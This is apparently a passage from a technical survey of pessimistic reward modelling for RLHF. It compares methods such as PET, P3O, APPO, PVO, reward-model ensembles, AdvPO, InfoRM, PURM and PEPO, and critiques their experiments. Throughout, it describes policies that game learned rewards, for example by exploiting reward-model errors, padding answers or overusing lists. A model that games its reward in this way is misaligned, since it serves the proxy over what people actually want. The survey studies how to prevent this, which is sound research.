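Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary fitted reward model and fine-tune it to be pessimistic. Their method, PET, minimises

ℓ(r, D) + α·{ E[ r(x, y_best) ] − E[ r(x, y_ref) ] }.

Here y_ref is a response from the reference policy, and y_best is the response that r scores highest among n samples from a fixed base policy. The penalty is the average gain, by r's scores, of best-of-n sampling over the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's average serves the same purpose as VPO's calibration condition, and the KL divergence does not appear. VPO penalises J*(r), a soft maximum of the scores, whereas PET penalises the average value of the highest score among n samples.

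At each training step, the current reward model selects the highest-scoring of n candidate responses for each prompt in a batch. A gradient step then improves the fit to a batch of comparisons, lowers the scores of the selected responses and raises the scores of the reference responses. This step can change any weight in the reward model, and only the fitting loss constrains the scores.

No policy needs training at this stage, because best-of-n sampling already solves the policy's side of the game. It picks the candidate with the highest reward under r, and no other way of choosing from the same n candidates can give a higher one. The gradient also doesn't need to account for r's effect on which candidate wins, because a small change in r replaces the winner only when two candidates are nearly tied, and the top score is then almost the same either way.

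Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set. All policies and reward models had about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a person. The supervised starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

With best-of-n sampling as the final policy, PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16, and from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. The ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at n = 128, so these values of n are too small to produce the decline that pessimism is supposed to prevent. The result therefore shows only that PET's reward model picks better summaries.

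### Is the KL penalty unnecessary?

A harder test came from training policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Xu and colleagues ran it on both reward models, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
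| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Dropping the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained on PET's reward model. This is good evidence that PET removed the errors that PPO would otherwise exploit. It also shows that a policy can move far from the reference policy and still write good summaries.

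The evidence that PET without a KL penalty beats ordinary training with one is weaker. Their win rates averaged 41.4% and 40.5% over two runs. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to ordinary PPO's 57.2% of the time, but to those of DPO, which has a built-in KL penalty, only 51.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues also list only one KL coefficient for PPO, so a weaker penalty might have worked better with PET's reward model than either no penalty or the one they used.

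Their theorem doesn't cover PPO without a KL penalty. It shows that best-of-n sampling with PET's reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, provided the data cover the resulting policy. With the 64 candidates used in PET training, best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, from the policy that supplies the candidates. The PPO policy ended up at 114 from the reference policy. PET had therefore penalised few responses of the kind that PPO went on to produce, and the good result depended on the reward model generalising to them. The table also reports results only from the end of a single training pass, so quality might still fall with longer training.

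The reference policy still influences PET. It provides the baseline, and the base policy is the same supervised model sampled at a higher temperature (with more randomness). PET thus applies this influence during reward training instead of policy training. The claim that KL regularisation is unnecessary is fair for the PPO step in this experiment, but the results do not establish it as a general rule.

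The second task was to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labelled the comparisons also gave the final scores, so the true reward was known. PET with PPO scored 98.3 in the first run, against 95.0 for DPO. The reported average over two runs is 96.1, which implies that the second run scored 93.9, below DPO.

RPO, the single-loss value penalty, did worse than DPO on both tasks in these trials, averaging 33.6% against 37.5% on summaries and 93.1 against 95.0 on reviews over two runs. RPO was a rival to Xu and colleagues' own method, but they used its published code and removed a chat template that had lowered its scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, a later version of the PET paper, adds that the ordinary reward model favoured long responses and that PET largely removed this bias.

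### P3O and PRPO: an opponent that follows the policy

PET finishes updating the reward model before PPO begins. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating it throughout policy training, so the updates can correct each new weakness that the policy exploits. The paper's main method, P3O, also replaces the reward model with a preference model p(y, y′), which directly predicts the probability that raters prefer y to y′. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cycles in which raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

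P3O trains the policy π to maximise, and the preference model p to minimise,

p(π, π̄) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1/α)·KL(p_fit ‖ p).

The first term is the probability that a response from π beats one from a comparison policy π̄, which is mainly a moving average of recent versions of π. The last term measures how far p's predictions depart from those of the originally fitted model, p_fit, on pairs of responses like those in the data. Gupta and colleagues print a minus sign before this term, but that would reward p for departing from p_fit, which contradicts their description.

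The policy and the preference model p both start from their ordinary fitted versions. In each iteration, the policy takes a gradient step toward responses that p predicts will win, and p takes a gradient step toward predicting that those responses lose. The preference model can change its prediction for any pair, but changing it for pairs like those in the data worsens its fit. It can therefore lower its predictions the most for responses unlike any that raters compared.

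The reward-based variant, PRPO, makes the same updates with a reward model, so its predictions must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the log-odds of winning replaced the probability of winning in PRPO's objective, the first term would become the difference in average reward between π and π̄. The result would be close to the game behind RPO, except that RPO's comparison policy stays fixed.

The choice of comparison policy matters as much as the choice of calibration policy does in VPO. Gupta and colleagues show this with three answers, a, b and c, where raters always prefer a to b and never compare c with either. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the opponent can choose both its own answer and the unknown preferences. If the policy always gives a, the opponent gives c and sets the preferences so that c always beats a. If the policy always gives c, the opponent gives a and makes a always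 beat c. The safest policy gives a and c half the time each, which guarantees a win probability of only 25%, so pessimism leads it to give c half the time despite having no data on c.

The remedy is to restrict the opponent to answers that the data cover. Always giving answer *a* then guarantees a win rate of at least 50%. Gupta and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this restricted game wins at least half the time, minus an error term, against any policy that the data cover. The error shrinks as the data determine the preferences more precisely.

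The practical algorithm departs from this theory in two ways. It maximises an upper bound on the value of the game, so the guarantee does not apply to it. It also approximates the restriction by mixing the data's response distribution into π̄, although that distribution's share was set to zero in the language experiments. Gupta and colleagues explain that the data distribution was already similar to the reference policy, so mixing it in made no difference.

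### P3O and PRPO on summaries and assistants

The first experiment used TL;DR again, with a 770-million-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models. The second trained an assistant on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and every model had 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with the reference policy's, evaluating every pair in both orders.

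The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm) and Nash-EMA, which trains against a preference model without pessimism. Gupta and colleagues tuned every method for its best score from the Gemini judge. On summaries, the tuned KL coefficients were 1 for DPO, 0.1 for REINFORCE and 0.00001 for P3O and PRPO.

On summaries, the win-rate curves for P3O and PRPO rose above those of all the baselines and stayed there for 20,000 steps, while DPO's declined substantially. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on the learned reward but lower with the judge, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. P3O did better than PRPO.

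On the assistant task, Nash-EMA matched the pessimistic methods, but its responses were 40–50% longer than theirs, and more than half contained lists. REINFORCE formatted nearly every response as a list. When the judge was instructed to favour responses that were helpful but not too wordy, P3O and PRPO clearly beat both Nash-EMA and REINFORCE.

The summary judge's instructions weaken the first result because they described an expert who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", which favours any method that avoids padding. Short summaries can also leave out important details. In one published example, a runner describes pelvic and knee pain after having a baby. The P3O and PRPO summaries both omit the birth, which a doctor would want to know about, while Nash-EMA's longer summary mentions it. The pessimistic methods did avoid a well-known form of reward hacking, but a judge with neutral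 instructions might have found a smaller gap.

The paper is inconsistent about how far the policies moved from the reference policy. According to the main text, REINFORCE stayed closer to it on summaries than P3O and PRPO did, but a figure caption in the appendix describes the pessimistic methods as consistently closer. If the main text is right, the result supports PET's finding that a large KL divergence does not necessarily mean poor quality.

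### The cost of sampling during reward training

The single-loss methods need no new responses when training on a fixed data set, and they use only two language models, the policy and a frozen reference policy.

PET has to generate many more responses. With n = 64, a thousand prompts require 64,000 candidates. Because the base policy never changes, engineers could in principle generate the candidates once and rescore them as the reward model changes. P3O needs new responses at every step because both the policy and its comparison policy keep changing. It also involves up to five models: the policy, its moving average, the reference policy, the preference model being trained and the original fitted one.

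PET takes extra work, but engineers can reuse its reward model with a different optimiser or policy. P3O's preference model is less reusable because its predictions have adapted to one policy. With both methods, engineers can choose the size of the reward or preference model separately from that of the policy, which the single-loss form does not allow.

### Value as a sum over time

In control tasks, raters compare *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions such as a short clip of a robot arm moving. The reward model scores each state-action pair, and a trajectory's reward is the sum r(τ) = Σ r(s_h, a_h). The Bradley-Terry model applies to these sums, so comparisons show which clip was better overall but not which moment made it better. The value of a policy, V(r, π), is the expected sum of rewards along the trajectories it produces.

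A penalty on this value is hard to compute from a fixed data set. A language model can produce a response on its own, but a robot's trajectory also depends on how the world reacts to each action. Finding out where a new policy would lead requires running it or building a model of the environment. Earlier theoretical work by Zhan and colleagues maximised the worst-case value over *confidence sets* of plausible rewards and environment models, which no practical algorithm can do with neural networks.

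### APPO: charging the adversary for each departure

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the confidence set with a cost. Their method, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model r̂ to the comparisons. For a given policy π, the adversary then chooses the reward r that minimises

V(r, π) − V(r, μ) + (1/α)·E| [r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)] |,

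where μ is the policy that collected the data, and τ and τ′ are trajectories from it. The first two terms compare the policy's value with that of μ, just as PET compares best-of-n sampling with the reference policy. The last term charges the adversary for changing the predicted difference in reward between two recorded trajectories. It needs no human labels, so unlabelled trajectories can be used for it.

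Suppose that each trajectory is at most C times as likely under the best policy as under μ. Changing the rewards can then lower the best policy's value, relative to that of μ, by at most C times the average change in the predicted differences. If 1/α is greater than C, the penalty on the adversary for changing the rewards always exceeds this reduction in relative value. The two amounts cancel in the decomposition of the loss, leaving the error in r̂ on covered trajectories and the error from optimising the policy imperfectly.

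APPO avoids running the policy by working with action values. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let Q(s, π) be its average over the actions that π would take. A standard identity gives

V(r, π) − V(r, μ) = E[ Σ ( Q(s_h, π) − Q(s_h, a_h) ) ], with states and actions from μ.

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from recorded states and actions. Q also determines the reward, because r(s, a) equals Q(s, a) minus the expected value of Q(s′, π) at the next state s′. Kang and Oh therefore let the adversary change Q directly.

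The two updates then alternate. The first lowers Q for the actions the policy would choose and raises it for the recorded actions, while keeping the implied differences between trajectories close to those of r̂. The second shifts the policy toward actions with a high Q. APPO thus avoids the sampling that PET and P3O require, but it still has to train two models against each other.

### Results with 500 and 1,000 comparisons

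Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as turning a dial or opening a drawer. Their *medium-replay* data came from the training histories of other agents and contained 300,000 to 2.4 million steps per task. They used 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step clips and labelled them using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

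The main baseline was implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm for fixed data sets, trained on an ordinary fitted reward. APPO succeeded in 55% of attempts and IQL in 50%, averaged over the tasks and both numbers of comparisons. Each algorithm did much better than the other on some tasks. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where IQL almost always failed. APPO succeeded 27% of the time at sweeping an object, compared with 87% for IQL.

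On the button task, APPO even beat the 56% success rate of IQL trained on the true reward. The true reward has no errors, so better handling of reward errors cannot explain this result. Some of the difference between APPO and IQL must come from the rest of the learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism.

The same two researchers later reported more serious problems. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, reran IQL after trying two values for one of its settings, and its average on the same tasks rose to 56%, slightly above APPO's. They also tested *medium-expert* data, which mixes expert trajectories with noisy and random ones. There APPO's success rate fell to less than half of IQL's:

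| Data | Comparisons | IQL | APPO | PVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 500 | 54% | 54% | 66% |
| Medium-replay | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 69% |
| Medium-expert | 500 | 58% | 26% | 68% |
| Medium-expert | 1,000 | 68% | 23% | 73% |

Each figure is an average over eight tasks with five runs per task. On the sweeping task with medium-expert data, IQL succeeded 99% of the time and APPO less than 4%. APPO also trailed IQL on three simulated walking and running tasks. Kang and Oh describe APPO's training as unstable and say that it can fail even after tuning. This criticism is credible because they designed the method.

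### PVO: the same matching without an adversary

The last column of the table shows their replacement, preference-based value optimization (PVO). PVO has no value penalty. It keeps APPO's idea of matching differences between trajectories and drops the adversary. Let r_Q be the reward implied by Q when the policy always takes the action with the highest Q. PVO minimises

Σ { [r_Q(τ) − r_Q(τ′)] − [r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)] }²

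over pairs of recorded trajectories, and its policy then takes the action with the highest Q. There are no alternating updates and there is no penalty weight to set.

The practical version shares its network design and most of its training procedure with IQL but fits Q differently, so its lead over IQL is fairly direct evidence for the new loss. Two other algorithms also improved when Kang and Oh gave them this loss. Kang and Oh suggest that the standard loss passes reward errors from one step to the next, while theirs spreads the errors over a whole trajectory. They also prove that a version of APPO with the squared loss would work in theory, but they do not benchmark it. Doing so could have shown whether the adversary still helps once the loss is better.

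PVO trades some theoretical protection for stability. APPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy, which is the usual benefit of pessimism, while PVO's requires the data to cover every policy that its value functions could lead to. But to halve the error bound, PVO needs about four times as many unlabelled trajectories, compared with about sixteen times as many for APPO. Both need about four times as many labelled comparisons.

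In practice, Kang and Oh train PVO's policy as IQL does, by imitating recorded actions and giving more weight to those with higher estimated value. This makes the policy unlikely to choose actions that are absent from the data, however high their Q-values. PVO's good results therefore do not show that control tasks can do without protection against overestimated values.

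## Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the reward

A value penalty lowers scores without any estimate of how wrong they are. The more common form of pessimism makes that estimate first and then subtracts it:

r_low(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − λ·u(x, y).

Here u(x, y) estimates the reward model's error at one response, and the penalty weight λ sets how much of it to subtract. Engineers train the policy on r_low instead of r̂, usually with the same algorithm and KL penalty. A suitable u is hard to find, but if λ·u bounds the error, it serves as the margin Γ in the decomposition of the loss, and the guarantee that depends only on coverage of the comparator applies.

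### Confidence sets

The theory starts from the set of all rewards that the data leave plausible. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit r̂ by maximum likelihood and keep every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well:

ℓ(r, D) ≤ ℓ(r̂, D) + ζ.

With a large enough ζ, this *confidence set* contains the true reward with high probability. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, picks the policy with the best worst-case value over the set. It measures value relative to the average reward of a reference distribution, which fixes the baseline. FREEHAND can nearly match any target policy that the data cover, with a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially. The proof allows reward functions of any form, as long as the class is not too complex. Zhan and colleagues also show that data can be sufficient for a learner that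 observes the reward of every step but insufficient for one that has only comparisons of whole trajectories.

Finding the worst reward in the set is computationally hard in general. A suggested practical substitute is to drop the hard limit on the fitting loss and penalise the adversary for poor fit with a Lagrange multiplier. With a multiplier of 1/α, this is the game that VPO solves.

### The lower confidence bound for linear rewards

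Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of d known features and θ holds the weights to be fitted. Each comparison then carries information only about the difference between the features of its two responses. Collect these differences in the matrix

V = κI + Σ (φ_w − φ_l)(φ_w − φ_l)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over comparisons and κ is a small constant that makes V invertible. V is large in directions that the comparisons explore thoroughly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with high probability the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones,

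(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ b².

Now let g be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector. The policy's lowest value over the ellipsoid, relative to the reference, is

g·θ̂ − b·√(gᵀV⁻¹g).

This is the *lower confidence bound*. The first term is the fitted advantage over the reference, and the second is the margin for error. For example, suppose 100 comparisons vary only the first of two features, by one unit each, and a single comparison varies only the second, also by one unit. With κ ignored and b = 1, a policy that exceeds the reference by one unit in the first feature has a margin of 0.1, and a policy that exceeds it by one unit in the second has a margin of 1. If their fitted advantages are 1.0 and 1.5, their lower bounds are 0.9 and 0.5, so subtracting the margin reverses their ranking.

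The reference vector serves the same purpose as π_cal in a value penalty. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, and without a reference the margin grows without limit as κ shrinks. Subtracting the second response's features as the reference leaves g = (0, 1), which removes the unknown weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

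They also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy fitted by plain maximum likelihood falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The theoretical radius b is of little use as a setting, though. It includes a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R bounds the absolute value of the reward, because a comparison between very unequal responses nearly always has the same result and so gives little information about the size of the gap. For rewards between −5 and 5, this factor is about 150, which would outweigh any difference between policies. Practical methods keep the form of the bound and tune its scale.

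### Ensembles of reward models

Neural reward models have no fixed features, so most methods estimate the error by training an ensemble of models and measuring how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models with uncertainty estimates, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. The members usually train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds. Their scores tend to agree where the training comparisons determine the answer and to differ elsewhere.

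Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The three rules can disagree completely, as in this example with five members and λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores from the five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
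| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | **2.00** | **1.80** | **1.99** |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | **3.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| C | 1.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | **2.80** | **1.20** | **2.48** |

B has the highest mean, A the highest minimum, and C the highest score under the variance rule. Taking the mean is not pessimistic, since a single inflated score raises it. The minimum needs no tuning, but one low score can give a low reward to a response that the other four members rate highly. Under the variance rule, B ranks first when λ is below about 0.15, A when it is above about 1.29, and C in between.

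The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking. Hahami and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a full distribution and deriving the effective reward from it. For normally distributed rewards, this can lead to the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

### The first ensemble experiments

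Coste and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, following the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The policy's starting version produced two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of these labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members.

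With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither the minimum nor the variance rule showed any over-optimisation. The mean over-optimised only when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract says up to 70%). Coste and colleagues report gains of this size for all three rules, including the mean, so much of the improvement came from averaging out noise. Pessimism mattered mainly for preventing the later decline in gold score.

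Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold score. Ensembles kept their advantage with larger reward models and more data.

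These are small models by today's standards, and later comparisons have been less favourable to ensembles, partly because members can share the same errors. Scoring with an ensemble of five also takes five times the memory and computation of a single model. Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each need about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Much of the later work is therefore on estimating the error from one model.

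### Error estimates from a single model's features

A neural reward model usually ends in a linear layer, r(x, y) = w·e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the vector of activations just before it. Treating e as fixed features makes the linear theory usable again. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the error as

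u(x, y) = b·√(e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹e(x, y)),

where M is a small multiple of the identity plus the sum of e·eᵀ over all responses in the comparison data. The estimate is large when a response's features are unlike those in the data. Once M⁻¹ is available, it costs about d² multiplications per response. With 4,096 features that is about 17 million, compared with billions per token for running the reward model itself.

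The formula departs from the linear theory because M adds up the features of individual responses, while comparisons carry information only about the differences between responses. Suppose the two responses in every pair have the same length, but long pairs and short pairs are both common. The data then cannot be used to tell whether raters prefer longer answers, yet length is well covered by M's measure.

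Their method, AdvPO, doesn't subtract u from each score. It looks for the worst set of final-layer weights for the policy as a whole, within the ellipsoid that M defines. If g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, the worst reward is

r̂(x, y) − b·e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The penalty lowers a response's reward most when the response's features point in the direction the policy has moved, away from the reference responses, especially if the data cover that direction poorly. It raises the reward of a response whose features point the opposite way.

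AdvPO is less pessimistic than methods that penalise each response separately. Suppose the weight on length is uncertain, and a policy gives answers 100 words longer than the reference half the time and 100 words shorter the other half. In a linear model, any error in that weight cancels out in the policy's average reward. AdvPO therefore applies no penalty for this uncertainty, while a per-response penalty lowers the scores of both the longer and shorter answers.

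Zhang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models trained on human comparisons, using GPT-4 and human labellers as judges. On TL;DR summaries, AdvPO won 67% of comparisons against PPO with a per-response penalty based on the same u, and lost 30%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 36% and lost 24.5%. The per-response version beat an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models by 64% to 26% on summaries and 39.5% to 31% on dialogue.

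The reference responses account for much of AdvPO's lead on summaries. AdvPO beat a variant without them by 74% to 17%. It beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%, but by only 55% to 39% when PPO also used the references. The comparison with the per-response penalty therefore mixes the effect of the worst-case objective with the effect of good reference summaries.

### Distance in a compressed representation

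*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model's features as well as the penalty. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short random vector s before scoring it. Training favours vectors that predict the raters' choices and penalises any other information they carry about the response. This is meant to discard features such as length when they are irrelevant to quality.

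During policy training, the penalty is λ times the Mahalanobis distance

D(x, y) = √((s − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(s − μ)),

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of s for responses from the reference policy. This has the same form as the linear margin, except that S comes from the reference policy's responses and V from the comparisons. The method therefore comes close to a divergence penalty. But the KL divergence grows with any change in wording, while D grows only if the change affects the compressed representation.

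Miao and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helped mainly on prompts that test harmlessness, where the version with the penalty won 15 to 26 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with 3 to 12 points on helpfulness prompts. Against InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty, the distance penalty had a larger lead on helpfulness, where it won 51–62% of comparisons and lost 13–17%, than on harmlessness, where it won 30–33% and lost 24–28%.

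The distance is informative only when it is measured in InfoRM's representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the features of an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to responses that exploited the reward. Engineers therefore can't simply add this penalty to an existing reward model.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also learn to predict its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, PURM, that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward. PURM predicts the chance that one response beats another by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over both reward distributions. Maximum likelihood training lowers σ for pairs the model ranks correctly and raises it for pairs it ranks incorrectly.

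Sun and colleagues found that subtracting σ directly worked poorly. They define u as the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses. For two distributions with the same σ, the overlap is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²)),

which is 1 when the means are equal and about 0.61 when they are two standard deviations apart. The trained reward is μ − λu, with λ = 10.

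This measure can give almost no penalty to an isolated, extremely high score, which is just what a policy finds when it exploits an error in the learned reward. If most responses have means near 0 and a new one scores 10, all with σ = 1, the overlap is about 0.000004, so the new response is barely penalised. The penalty would grow only if such responses became common or the model gave the outlier a large σ.

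PURM nonetheless did well in training. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
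| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

Ensembles delayed the decline in this test but barely changed the peak, a much weaker result than in the 2023 experiments. PURM raised the peak by more than five points using a single model.

Pessimism is meant for sparse data, not for disagreement among raters, but the uncertainty estimate u reflects both. In separate tests, u rose on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text, where the reward model had little relevant data. It also rose as Sun and colleagues reversed more training labels, until half were wrong.

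*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a method that predicts a range for each reward. UARM requires numerical ratings instead of comparisons. It learns a set of quantiles of the rating and uses held-out data to choose intervals that contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. The width of the interval measures uncertainty.

UARM uses this width in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each response. UARM multiplies it by

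signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval.

In their example, a group of four answers has a mean score of 9. A padded answer scores 20 and a good short one scores 8. Ordinary GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. If the padded answer's interval is very wide, UARM shrinks its advantage almost to zero. This differs from pessimism in the usual sense because training still reinforces the padded answer slightly and, since the group mean is unchanged, still discourages the good one.

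The reported experiments test only the reward model. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, UARM predicted ratings better than the alternatives, explaining 54.3% of the variance on one data set versus 52.7% for the next best method. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work, so the abstract's claim that UARM reduces reward hacking lacks direct support. The 90% guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out data, which becomes less true as the policy changes.

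### An ensemble of DPO policies

The minimum rule also works without a separate reward model, since every DPO policy implies a reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. PEPO then puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common baseline and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability that any of the policies gives it.

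Suppose one member gives answers a, b and c probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Ignoring the adjustment, the lowest values for each answer are 60%, 10% and 5%. Dividing these by their total of 75% gives 80%, 13.3% and 6.7%. Answer c ends up well below its average of 17.5% because only one member rates it highly.

A language model has too many possible responses to add up these minimums over all of them. PEPO can instead draw a response from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability given by the member it was drawn from. In the example, this accepts 75% of draws. PEPO needs more draws when the members disagree more. A faster approximation combines the members' probabilities one token at a time.

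Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover, without requiring knowledge of the distribution that produced the responses. The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, and that the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted separately. It also requires more ensemble members than they use in practice. With one prompt, three responses and 90% confidence, their formula gives 16 members, but two or three worked best in the experiments. Adding members also leaves less data for each.

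They argue that RPO, the single-loss value penalty, loses its guarantee when the data distribution is unknown. This matters in practice because public data sets such as UltraFeedback contain responses from many models, some of them proprietary. But RPO's imitation loss needs only samples from its baseline, which the preferred responses in the data provide, so the practical disadvantage is smaller than the argument suggests.

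The experiments include a rare direct comparison between an ensemble and a value penalty. After training on UltraFeedback, the judge for AlpacaEval 2 compared each method's responses with those of the starting model:

| Starting model | PEPO | DPO plus imitation loss (as in RPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are at most 1.6 points, so the differences are clear. But the comparison uses each method's best epoch, so it measures peak quality more than resistance to over-optimisation. With enough ensemble members, PEPO also resisted over-optimisation better, since its win rate levelled off, whereas plain DPO's rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply.

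### How this differs from a value penalty

An uncertainty penalty requires an explicit estimate of the error in the learned reward at each response. A value penalty acts on the whole reward function, through the best policy under it, and needs no such estimate. AdvPO falls between the two because it estimates the error but applies the worst case to the policy as a whole.

In the earlier example with three answers, raters compared a with b and never saw c. Suppose five reward models all happen to score c close to 3. The variance is then tiny, so an ensemble penalty has almost no effect and the policy gives c most of its probability. A value penalty lowers c's score anyway, unless π_cal also produces c that often. If the five scores for c vary widely, the ensemble penalty can push c's probability below what the reference policy gives it, which a value penalty calibrated to that policy would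 not do.

An uncertainty penalty is also easier to inspect than a value penalty. Before training any policy, engineers can check whether u is high on the responses that raters dislike. A value penalty produces only the lowered scores, so engineers have to compare a penalised reward model with an ordinary one to see what changed.

The costs fall at different stages:

| Method | Extra work in fitting | Extra work in training or using the policy |
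|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five reward models | Four more models to train | Four more models score every response |
| AdvPO | One pass over the data to compute M | A matrix product per response, and an update of g as the policy changes |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | A special reward model and a sample of reference responses | One distance per response |
| PURM | A second output on the reward model | Overlap with stored distributions |
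| PEPO | About the same total as DPO, split among members | Every member runs whenever the policy generates text |
| VPO and RPO | No separate reward model | One imitation term in the policy's loss |
| PET | Many sampled responses per prompt, all scored | None |

PEPO also leaves engineers with several policies instead of one, which makes it awkward as an intermediate stage of training.

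## Keeping the policy close to the data

The methods described so far lower the learned reward, either while fitting it or afterwards. An older approach leaves the learned reward unchanged and limits how far the policy can move from responses that the data cover. The KL penalty is the standard example. It takes little compute because a language model's probabilities are known exactly, and many of the methods above keep it in some form. But it can fail to stop a policy from exploiting a rare, overrated response.

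### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The KL penalty is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), averaged over the policy's own responses. Because of the logarithm, making a response a thousand times rarer under π_ref adds only 6.9β to its penalty.

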